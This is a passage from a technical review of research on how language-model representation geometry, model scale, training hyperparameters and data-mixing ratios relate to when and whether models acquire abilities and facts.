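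The best evidence that size itself changes representation geometry comes from models that share a training recipe. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* examined whether the distances between hidden states line up with the directions the model uses to choose the next token. It covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. In models with hidden states of up to 1,024 numbers, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even while the loss kept improving, whereas models with 2,048 numbers or more kept it.

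The difference didn't show up in the loss curve or the usual summaries of variance. Xu traced it to a few dominant directions in the smaller models that had drifted away from the directions used for prediction, and removing those dominant directions restored the alignment. Xu's result doesn't distinguish between domains, and the change happens at far smaller sizes than Anderson's. But Xu could follow the change through training as well as across sizes, which isn't possible with only two finished models.

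## Controlled training runs: do representations change before abilities appear?

Training checkpoints can show whether a representation changes before, while or after an ability appears, which a comparison of finished models can't. Researchers have tracked the geometry of representations through the published checkpoints of open models and through their own small training runs. Hidden states change in a regular order during training, but the most consistent change comes so early, and for so many tasks, that it is little help in predicting any particular ability. When researchers vary the training recipe, the geometry reflects the recipe more than performance.

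### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues measured effective rank in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each passage. Both families went through the same three phases.

The rank collapses at the start of training, during the warm-up, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) is still rising towards its peak. The rank then expands by a factor of two or three, before shrinking again as variance concentrates in the directions that already had most of it. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have begun another round of expansion and compression late in its training.

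During the expansion, the models got better at reproducing short phrases from their training text. Li and colleagues measured this in Pythia by comparing the models' predictions with those of a lookup program. The program finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. Agreement rose through the expansion, peaked towards its end and then levelled off or fell slightly.

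Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose suddenly at about the point where this agreement levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved steadily through both phases. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends more on long-range context. The scoring may also matter, because a model can gain on SciQ by ranking the right option slightly higher, but it gets no credit for partial knowledge on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself.

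The same phases appear in a model too simple to answer questions. Li and colleagues trained a linear model to sort inputs into classes that stand for tokens. Its rank goes through all three phases if some classes are much more common than others and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are classes. If either condition is missing, the rank rises and levels off. The common classes separate first, and the rank grows as the model becomes more confident about them. By the time the rare classes start to separate, no unused dimensions remain, so the model encodes them mostly along the directions that already dominate, and the rank falls.

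Real training text meets both conditions, so uneven word frequencies could produce compression even if no new ability depended on it. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They also used one general sample of web text, so their curves can't show whether law and mathematics compress at different times.

Training after the text-prediction stage also changes the rank. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model built from Llama 3.1. Its rank rose while it learned from example answers and from preferences between answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before if it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer if it had 256. Both of Anderson's models had gone through instruction training, which could explain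 part of the difference between them.

### Six small models and eight tasks

Web text exercises many abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell when a model acquires any one of them. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, only on eight simple tasks. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, judging whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones (its parity), addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division). Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model.

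Billa counted an ability as acquired once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. By this standard the models acquired 142 of the 144. Both exceptions involve multiplying two-digit numbers. The smallest model never reached 50%, and Billa stopped training the largest one before it was expected to reach it.

The table gives the training step at which each model acquired four of the tasks at the middle level.

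| Task | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

At each checkpoint, Billa also calculated an effective rank for each task from the last layer's hidden states on 200 examples. In every model and for every task, this rank dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The drop was largest in the layers nearest the output. In the 25-million-parameter model, the rank for modular arithmetic fell to a minimum of 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

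The lowest value, which Billa calls the floor, differs between tasks. For modular arithmetic it was about 2.0 at every model size, while for multiplication it rose as the models grew. This is a small, controlled version of the pattern Anderson reported, in which geometry responds to scale in one domain but not in another. Yet the two abilities responded to scale almost identically. The smallest model acquired them at steps 6,500 and 6,900, and the largest at steps 3,500 and 3,400. A developer who looked only at the floors would have wrongly expected scale to affect the two abilities differently.

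Billa suggests that the rank's floor of 2.0 reflects the structure of the task. Remainders repeat in a cycle, like hours on a clock, so they can be placed on a circle, which fits into two dimensions. But the rank reaches its floor thousands of steps before the models can do modular arithmetic. A low rank at that stage could also mean that the model responds in nearly the same way to every prompt.

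### Why the early collapse is a poor warning

Billa's main claim is that effective rank can be used to predict when a model will acquire hard tasks. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication at the middle level, the rank reached its minimum before the model acquired the ability at all six model sizes, and again in repeats with three seeds. Easy tasks can't be predicted this way because the models acquire them while the rank is collapsing.

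The definitions nearly guarantee this result. Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard by how early the models learned them, and the hard ones take thousands of steps. The rank reaches its minimum within about the first thousand steps for every task, so the minimum has to come before anything the models learn late. Billa also searched for the minimum only in the first 10,000 steps, so any ability that appeared after that would have counted as a success for the method, however the geometry changed.

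An appendix that covers all three levels gives a rate of 89%, or eight cases out of nine, for the models with 25 and 85 million parameters. The case where the method failed is probably single-digit multiplication, a supposedly hard task that these models learned quickly, at steps 900 and 500.

The order also depends on what counts as acquiring an ability. Instead of accuracy, Billa tried using the log-probability of the correct answer, which can improve long before the model gets whole answers right. When an ability counted as acquired at half of the eventual improvement in log-probability, the minimum came first in every hard case in the smallest model but in only 22% of cases in the 85-million-parameter one. When the threshold was a quarter of the improvement, the minimum never came first. Billa prefers accuracy because the models still get at most 15% of answers right at the halfway threshold.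 Accuracy is a sensible measure of when a model can do a task, but the log-probability results mean that progress towards the ability is already under way when the supposed early signal arrives.

Even the 50% accuracy standard is doubtful for two of the easy tasks, because a model could pass it by guessing. Always answering "even" gets about half of the parity questions right, and always answering "less" gets about half of the two-digit comparisons right. The largest model "acquired" two-digit comparison at step 100, only a tenth of the way through its learning-rate warm-up.

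A useful precursor also has to be absent when a model won't gain the ability. The smallest model's rank for multiplication collapsed and recovered like all the others, but the model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. Billa's test on the Pythia models has the same problem. On logical deduction puzzles, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training, step 143,000. Its effective rank on these puzzles had fallen to 7.8 at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, which Billa counts as a warning about 49,000 steps ahead. The 410-million-parameter model's rank collapsed and recovered in the same way, with a floor of 6.8, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

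These runs show that the geometry of small models can predict that of larger ones. Billa ranked seven kinds of text by effective rank and found the same order in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and almost the same order at 2.8 billion. But the puzzle results show that two models can have similar geometry early in training and very different abilities at the end. Billa also found that the floor couldn't predict which task a model would learn first within either the easy or the hard group. Developers therefore can't use the method to forecast when an ability will appear, and the two failures make it doubtful that they can use it to forecast whether one will appear.

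It is also unclear whether the abilities depend on the collapse. In all of Billa's runs, the collapse coincided with the 1,000-step learning-rate warm-up, and Li and colleagues found the same timing in much larger models. The learning-rate schedule may determine when the collapse happens, whatever the model is learning. Repeating a run with a longer warm-up would test this. Billa tried a more direct intervention, freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, freezing the first layer made three-digit addition appear 8,000 steps earlier, but with a different seed, it made addition appear later.

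### What a probe can read from the hidden states

Billa also looked for information in the hidden states that the model couldn't yet use. He did this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained separately to read an answer from a model's hidden states. At the last checkpoint before each ability appeared, the probes did much better than the models. For parity, the probes were 87% to 94% accurate, while the models were 42% to 49% accurate.

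Most of that gap comes from the scoring. The models write their answers one character at a time, and Billa scored the probes on single characters but the models on whole answers. For parity, the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN", so the first letter determines the rest. A probe that picks the first letter at random and gets the others right will score six characters out of seven on average, or 86%, without any information about parity. The scoring has the same effect in addition. The smallest model got 43% of its two-digit sums right, and the probe got 75% of the characters right. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get all three digits of a sum right 42% of the time.

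Better controls can separate what a model has learned from what a probe can learn by itself. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token, through 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and OLMo-2 7B. It compares each probe with three control probes, trained on the untrained model's hidden states, on the prompt's tokens alone, and on random numbers. A probe is evidence of hidden knowledge only to the extent that it beats all three.

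### How the training recipe changes the geometry

When developers compare models of different sizes, the models usually also differ in batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment) and other settings known as hyperparameters. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these choices matter. The researchers trained 108 OLMo-type models with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying one hyperparameter at a time.

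Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a share of the highest possible rank. Several hyperparameters raised it without reliably improving the model:

- Larger batches raised the rank steadily. The loss improved at first and then got worse.
- Stronger weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero during training, also raised the rank. But the smallest models had their lowest loss with weak decay, while larger ones did better with somewhat stronger decay.
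- Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of close to zero, gave a higher rank and a higher loss.

Models trained on more tokens had both a higher rank and a lower loss, which helps explain why earlier studies linked high rank to good performance. Even this result is hard to attribute to the tokens, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant. The models trained on more tokens therefore had larger batches, which raise the rank on their own.

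As a result, models that perform equally well can differ widely in rank. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. The table shows how the correlation between geometry and loss changes when the analysis accounts for the recipe. The last column gives the share of the variation in loss that each measure explains beyond what model size, compute and tokens explain.

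| Measure | Correlation with loss | With hyperparameters held constant | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the unembedding | −0.70 | −0.26 | 0.3% |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | +0.77 | −0.05 | 0.2% |
| Cosine similarity within the unembedding | +0.60 | −0.10 | 0.4% |

Before the correction, the first two rows have opposite signs because a high rank is associated with lower loss in the unembedding but higher loss in the hidden states. The hidden-state correlation probably reflects model size, since small models have higher loss and narrower hidden states, which may fill a larger share of their available dimensions. A developer who already knows the model's size and number of training tokens would learn almost nothing more about its loss from any of the three measures.

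Kulkarni and colleagues found one partial exception. When they trained the finished models further on Python code, models with a higher hidden-state rank tended to have a lower loss on code, even with the hyperparameters held constant (a correlation of −0.68). The rank explained an extra 5% of the variation in loss. For further training on mathematical web pages, the correlation was −0.31 and the rank explained an extra 2.3%. The rank may therefore help predict how readily a model will learn a new domain, more so for code than for mathematics. But the study covers only these two domains, and its largest model has 75 million parameters.

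They advise comparing geometry only between models with matching training settings, and never stopping a run just because the rank is falling. Some of their best models had a fairly low rank.

### Studies in which geometry tracks accuracy

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports much stronger links. In 52 image classifiers, a last-layer measure similar to effective rank correlated with accuracy at 0.67 to 0.75 after correction for the number of parameters. In 15 language models from five families, the change in this measure between the first and last layers correlated at 0.69 with how well the hidden states separated news articles by topic. Model size barely correlated with how well they separated topics (0.07).

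The correction accounts only for size. The image classifiers come from 13 families, and the language models come from several developers who used their own data and hyperparameters. Any choice that affects both geometry and accuracy could produce these correlations, a problem Kulkarni and colleagues set out to remove. The language result also comes from a single task that small models can do well, so it provides little evidence about difficult abilities.

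Yadav tried to establish whether the geometry of hidden states affects performance by changing those states directly. Adding noise lowered accuracy, but noise destroys information as well as changing the geometry. Yadav also removed the directions with the least variance, keeping 95% of the total variance, and describes this as an improvement in geometry. Accuracy in three image networks changed by an average of −0.03 percentage points, when it should have risen if better geometry improved performance.

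Yadav's training experiment is more persuasive because its networks were trained under more similar conditions. Yadav trained 11 image networks on one dataset for the same number of passes and compared them during training. The last layer's effective dimension began to predict final accuracy earlier than the networks' current accuracy did. This is consistent with Kulkarni and colleagues, who also recommend comparing models with matching settings. But the 11 networks have different architectures, and picking the best architecture for image recognition is a different problem from predicting when a language model will learn a skill.

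### Timing a change and ranking models

A person's pulse rises when they start to run, so a continuous recording shows roughly when the run began. A single reading from each of ten runners wouldn't show who was fastest, because their pulses also depend on age and fitness. Effective rank can be informative in the first way and useless in the second. For a model m at training step t, one can write

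rank(m, t) = b(m) + c(m, t)

where b is a baseline that depends on the recipe and c is the change during training. Within a run, b is constant, so any movement in the rank comes from c. Between models, b can differ by far more than c. The 28-million-parameter models of Kulkarni and colleagues had the same loss with ranks of 40% and 80%, so a difference of several points between two models with different recipes would mean very little.

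They also found a case where an abrupt drop in rank was informative but low rank alone wasn't. Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, gets worse towards the end of its training, and the rank of its unembedding drops abruptly at the same time. Earlier researchers blamed the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model of the same size and configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward parts run in sequence rather than in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained it on fewer tokens with small batches, its rank fell a long way, but gradually, and the loss still didn't get worse, so low rank alone would have raised a false alarm.

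Even an abrupt drop can warn of a decline only if it comes first, and in Pythia-14M the two happened together. To show that a geometric change predicts an ability, researchers would need to shift when the ability appears without changing the learning-rate schedule, for example by giving the model more examples of one task. If the geometric change for that task shifted by a similar amount and still came first, a developer could use it to forecast the ability. None of these studies has run that test. Forecasts based on the model's attention circuits, covered in a later section, come closer to it.

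### Does size change the geometry when the recipe is constant?

All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so comparing them removes much of the confounding between size and training recipe. This makes Xu's result on small and large Pythia models especially relevant. The result comes from the version of the paper that Xu presented at ICML in 2026. The largest model that lost its prediction-aligned geometry during training has 410 million parameters, and the smallest that kept it has 1 billion, so we can't tell from these models whether the change with size is sudden or gradual.

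In November 2026, Xu's *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* replaced the conference version. The revision examines only finished models and leaves changes during training to future work. The conference version started from the assumption that the distances between hidden states carry their meaning, whereas the revision argues that distance can be misleading.

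To test this, Xu took the 5% of directions in the hidden state that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced each state's values along them with an average. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did. Yet in all ten models, it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average as the random changes did. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. Xu suggests that these directions make little difference to most of the vocabulary but help to separate the few plausible candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" at the end of a sentence about pouring milk.

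The conference version's broader point, that a summary of distances or variance can miss what matters for prediction, therefore still holds and now has better evidence. But the new effect appears in both small and large Pythia models, so it doesn't support the claim that size decides whether a model keeps its prediction-aligned geometry. That claim still rests on the conference version. The small Pythia models may also be unusual, since the decline that Kulkarni and colleagues studied in Pythia-14M didn't occur in their matching OLMo model. Tracking Xu's original measure through the training of small OLMo models would show whether the loss of alignment comes from size or from something particular to Pythia.

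## Theory and controlled mixtures: why one domain is learned only above a threshold

Measurements of geometry have helped little in predicting when a model will acquire an ability. The training data offer a more promising explanation of sudden learning. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that everything in the training text competes for a model's limited capacity. A small model may therefore learn almost none of one kind of material, while a somewhat larger one learns most of it. They prove this for an idealised learner and test it by training models on text mixed in known proportions.

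### Spending a limited capacity

Capacity here means the number of bits of information about the training data that a trained model holds. Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier experiments that well-trained models hold about two bits per parameter, so a model with 70 million parameters has a capacity of about 140 million bits. Gu and colleagues imagine a learner that reaches the lowest loss possible with a capacity of M bits. They ignore everything else about training, such as the learning rate and the number of tokens.

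The simplest case is a text that consists only of unrelated facts, such as people's birth years, all equally common. Let p be the probability that a given fact comes up at any point in the text. With the loss measured in bits, storing one more bit about any of the facts lowers the loss by p. Theorem 4.2 gives the lowest possible loss:

F(M) = C + p × max(H_tot − M, 0)

H_tot is the total number of bits in the facts, and C is the loss that remains once the model has stored every fact. No learner can do better, because a model that holds M bits can't remove more than M bits of uncertainty about the answers. Doubling the capacity doubles the number of facts stored, with no threshold.

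### When web text competes for the same capacity

Suppose that the facts make up a share r of the training text and the rest is web text that contains none of the same information. Capacity used for web text has diminishing returns, because the most useful bits capture common words and grammar and each further bit captures something rarer. If F₂(M) is the lowest possible loss on web text for a capacity of M bits, one more bit reduces that loss by −F₂′(M), the steepness of the curve at M.

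Spending one more bit on facts lowers the total loss by rp. Spending it on web text lowers the total loss by (1 − r) times −F₂′(M). The ideal learner works like someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the space it needs. It stores no facts at all as long as

−F₂′(M) > rp / (1 − r)

A larger model has already learned more from the web text, so the next bit of web text is worth less to it. At some capacity M₀ the two sides are equal. Theorem 4.3 describes what happens on either side:

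- If M is at most M₀, the model does no better on the facts than guessing.
- If M is at least M₀ + H_tot, the model knows all the facts.

In between, every additional bit of capacity goes to facts, because a further bit of web text is now worth less. The loss on the facts therefore falls in a straight line across a window H_tot bits wide. If the facts need only a small part of the model's capacity, this window is narrow and the change looks like a jump. (The full theorem also allows for loss curves with straight stretches, where M₀ is a range instead of a single point.)

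To locate the threshold, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, F₂(M) = C₂ + A·M^−α. Its steepness is then αA·M^−(α+1). Setting this equal to rp/(1 − r), and treating 1 − r as roughly constant, gives

M_thres ∼ (1/(rp))^(1/(α+1))

The symbol ∼ means "proportional to", and rp is how often one particular fact appears in the whole mixture. The same equation can be solved for frequency instead. A model of capacity M learns only facts that are more common than

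f_thres ∼ M^−(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 for the web text in their experiments. A model with ten times the capacity should therefore learn facts that are 10^1.283, or about 19, times rarer. A fact half as common needs a model about 1.7 times as large.

### Invented biographies in real web text

Testing this requires facts that a model can't learn from any other source. Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists. A program turned these into sentences, using five templates for each attribute and putting the attributes in a new order each time. The lengths of the lists imply about 46 bits of information per person, or 14.6 million bits for the main dataset of 320,000 people. That is about a tenth of what a 70-million-parameter model could hold at two bits per parameter.

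They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained Pythia-architecture models from scratch on the mixture. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

Models of 14 to 410 million parameters were each trained on 32 billion tokens, with biographies making up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the tokens. In all four mixtures, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then climbed quickly to more than 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the tokens.

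A similar jump appears when model size is fixed and only the mixture changes. The table gives the accuracy of a 70-million-parameter model on the 320,000 people, averaged over three seeds. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

| Share of biographies (r) | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
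| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

A model with 410 million parameters was trained on a mixture that included data about 1.28 million people. Its accuracy on that data stayed near zero when the data made up 30% or less of the training mixture, and reached 80% when it made up 40%. The jump also appears in the validation loss, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain it.

Much longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing. Training the 410-million-parameter model four times as long, with each biography appearing about 200 times, also made no difference.

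If only the total number of exposures mattered, halving the share of biographies would double the training needed. This held for shares above 0.4, but below that the training needed rose much faster. At 0.25, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice what an exponential curve predicted. The general pattern was the same with other batch sizes, learning rates and schedules.

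### Where the measurements depart from the theory

Accuracy rises more gradually than Theorem 4.3 implies. The biographies would fill about a tenth of the 70-million-parameter model's capacity. If learning starts at a share of 0.25, the theorem implies that the model knows every fact by a share of about 0.28. Only 19 million of the parameters lie outside the embeddings, and if only these store facts, that share rises to about 0.38. Measured accuracy was 40% at a share of 0.40 and still only 87% at 0.80, probably partly because the theorem assumes a fully trained model, while these runs stopped after a fixed number of tokens.

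The two model sizes can also be compared to check how the threshold moves. With S people in the dataset, each fact's share of the biographies is proportional to 1/S, so the threshold share should be roughly proportional to S/M^(α+1). The 410-million-parameter model had four times as many people to learn as the 70-million-parameter one, but 5.9 times the parameters. Its threshold should therefore have been lower, at a share of roughly 0.12 to 0.18, but it was between 0.3 and 0.4.

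The measurements fit the predicted effect of S well. With a share of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model scored 39.8% when the dataset covered 720,000 people and 1.2% when it covered 800,000. Scaling that threshold up to 1.28 million people gives a share of about 0.3, close to the measured value. The theory therefore seems to describe the competition within one model better than the difference between two models. The larger model had far fewer training tokens per parameter, which could explain some of the gap.

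Gu and colleagues tested the effect of model size M more directly, using facts about 10,000 people in 100 groups, some of which appeared much more often than others. For each model, they went from the most common group to the rarest and found the first on which accuracy dropped below 80%. The frequency of that group fell as M^−1.152, so a tenfold larger model learned facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times. They consider this close, but the theory requires an exponent above 1 whatever the value of α. The better test is therefore the part above 1, which was 0.152 instead of the predicted 0.283.

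They also found that learning jumped as the mixing ratio rose in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on only 2 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on only 1 billion. The larger model saw about one token for every seven parameters. It can't have run out of capacity, so something else must have kept it from learning the biographies when they made up a small share of the data.

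### Simple procedures and real facts

The theorems cover facts, where each stored bit is useful by itself, but a procedure may be useless until the model has learned all of it. Even so, Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in two simple calculations.

One task was finding the slope of a line through two points. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the result with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy again jumped as either model size or the mixing ratio increased. At a mixing ratio of 0.4, a model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 5% of the 99 million possible problems. They take this as evidence that it had learned a procedure.

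That figure overstates how much the model had to generalise. A slope depends only on the differences between the coordinates, and there are about 39,000 possible pairs of differences. The 3.5 million training examples cover most of these pairs, many of them dozens of times. The worked examples also include the subtractions, so a model could succeed by learning to subtract and memorising the simplified fractions.

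The other task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, is harder to solve from memory. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% after fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists. But these examples also show each step, comparing two numbers at a time. Neither task tests whether a model can work out the steps itself, and Gu and colleagues leave more complex reasoning to future work.

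To test facts from real training data, the paper uses PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata. How often each fact appeared in the training text could not be counted, so the paper uses monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page instead. For each model, it estimates how popular a topic had to be for the model to answer about 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law in model size, with a different exponent for each family.

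PopQA supports the idea that larger models know rarer facts, but not that they learn them suddenly, because the method returns a cut-off even if accuracy rises gradually with popularity. The relationship is also loose. When Gu and colleagues fitted it to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also links factual recall to model size and topic frequency in a single formula.

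### Many thresholds in one smooth curve

The average loss can fall smoothly even if every fact has its own threshold. This happens in the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues, where a network learns separate skills in order from most to least used. The quantisation model assumes that the k-th most used skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).

A model that has learned the first n skills pays a fixed penalty whenever the text calls for a later one. The total penalty is proportional to the combined frequency of all the later skills:

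Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss is proportional to N^−α, which is the usual scaling law. The rarest skill the model has learned then has a frequency proportional to N^−(α+1). Gu and colleagues derive the same threshold by assuming a power law for the loss, which Michaud and colleagues instead derive from a power law for frequencies. In both accounts, training allocates capacity to whatever lowers the loss most, so a small model leaves out what appears least often.

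Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that meets these assumptions. It has 500 tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, a network must determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones. As the researchers gave small networks more neurons or more data, the networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law. The results were less regular for network size than for data, possibly because the starting weights influenced which tasks a network learned.

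The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. They also concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and that the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run for each size.

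Grouping 10,000 tokens by whether the model would adjust its parameters in similar ways to predict them better gives an estimate of how often it uses each skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the loss curve implies. The estimated uncertainty is 0.2 or more, so the agreement is only weak support for the theory.

Limited capacity can also produce a power law without any separate skills. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone and represents every word by a fixed random list of N numbers, with N smaller than the vocabulary. With realistic word frequencies, the theory reproduces the form of the usual scaling laws in some conditions, and its predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

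This model has a soft threshold. For a word with frequency p, the share of the predictable pattern that the model misses is ν/(p + ν), where ν falls as N grows. The model misses 9% when p = 10ν, 50% when p = ν, and 91% when p = ν/10. Frequency still determines what the model learns, but learning improves gradually as N grows, with no jump at a particular size.

### When a whole domain jumps

All the biographies in the main experiments were equally common, so they crossed the threshold together. Most real domains contain both common and rare material. Legal text, for example, mentions a few famous cases constantly and most others hardly ever. As a model grows, it should learn such a domain piece by piece, so its average score on the domain should improve gradually even if each fact has a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues likewise write that jumps may be less apparent in varied real datasets,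 although individual facts or procedures could still be missing below a threshold.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, work this out for several domains at once. They assume that all domains share the same basic skills and that each also has specialised skills of its own, whose frequencies follow a power law. The domains then compete for the capacity left over after the basics. If a domain is a small part of the mixture and all domains have the same exponent b, their approximate solution implies

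reducible loss in the domain ∼ (its share of the tokens)^−b/(b+1)

With b = 0.283, doubling the domain's share lowers its reducible loss by about 14%, whatever the starting share. A threshold remains only at very low shares, where even the domain's most common specialised skill isn't worth the capacity and the model learns no specialised skills. Above that threshold, the model adds them gradually.

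Dai and Zheng fitted this theory to 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 real domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, the predicted losses were off by 2.06% on average, compared with 2.21% for the best existing formula. Real domains can therefore respond quite smoothly to their share of the data. But all 64 models were the same size, so this test can't show whether a domain jumps as models grow.

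Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the best training mixture would then always match the mixture on which the developer wants the model to do well. Dai and Zheng point out that in practice the two often differ a lot, so they add a second source of loss, which shrinks as the model sees more examples from a domain. With this term, the average error falls to 1.53%, and the best mixture gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn.

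These theories suggest another explanation for Anderson's comparison of law and mathematics. If the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models had the same training data, the larger one should be able to learn facts 12 to 16 times rarer. Arithmetic for school word problems is probably common enough for the smaller model to have learned it already, while much legal material may be too rare for the smaller model but common enough for the larger one. The larger model would then improve more in law even if legal reasoning had no special tendency to crystallise. Testing this would require counts of legal and mathematical material in the training data, which Meta hasn't published.

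### Forgetting and competition during training

Unlike an ideal learner, which weighs all the data at once, a real model learns from one batch at a time. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes how learning in batches can lead to a similar threshold. In its theory, a model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the feature's strength. A rare feature stays only if its utility is at least that of the weakest common feature the model has room for.

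Suppose the utility of the i-th common feature is 1/i² and the rare feature's utility is 0.0025. The model then needs a width of 20 to learn the rare feature, since 1/20² = 0.0025. If the rare task becomes half as common, the model needs a width of 29. Complex tasks also need larger models, because they spread their value over many weak features.

A model that is too narrow learns something from each rare example, but training on the common tasks soon overwrites it. Huang and colleagues showed this with a mixture of simple regression tasks. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented its examples together, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small models learned part of the task each time and lost it before the next examples arrived. Large models kept more of it and built on it because they had largely finished learning the common tasks, so training on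 those tasks changed their parameters only slightly.

They then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, adding new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their updates for different tasks interfered less with each other. This could help explain why the 70-million-parameter model didn't learn the biographies even after thousands of repetitions. It can't fully explain the jump in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which was large but had hardly begun to learn its web text.

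*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) argues that capacity does not explain such thresholds. In this account, an ability appears when all the parts of a circuit inside the model align at the same time, and a partly built circuit brings no benefit. Updates from other text keep pulling the parts out of alignment. Below a certain share of relevant text, these updates always outweigh those that build the circuit, so it can't survive.

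Dong further trained Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, where a model can predict the next token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. At 70 million parameters, none of the 12 runs with a share of repeated passages up to 0.26 learned to do this, while four of the five runs at 0.28 did. At a share of 0.20, using eight times as many tokens per step didn't help. This matches what Gu and colleagues found, that the share matters more than the total amount.

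The two explanations differ in how fast the threshold should fall with model size. Dong's threshold fell from 0.27 at 70 million parameters to about 0.17 at 410 million, a factor of 1.6. With an exponent of α + 1, it should have fallen by a factor of seven to ten. This is good evidence that the copying threshold has a different cause, although Dong tested only three model sizes. It is weaker evidence about facts, which take up much more capacity than a single copying circuit.

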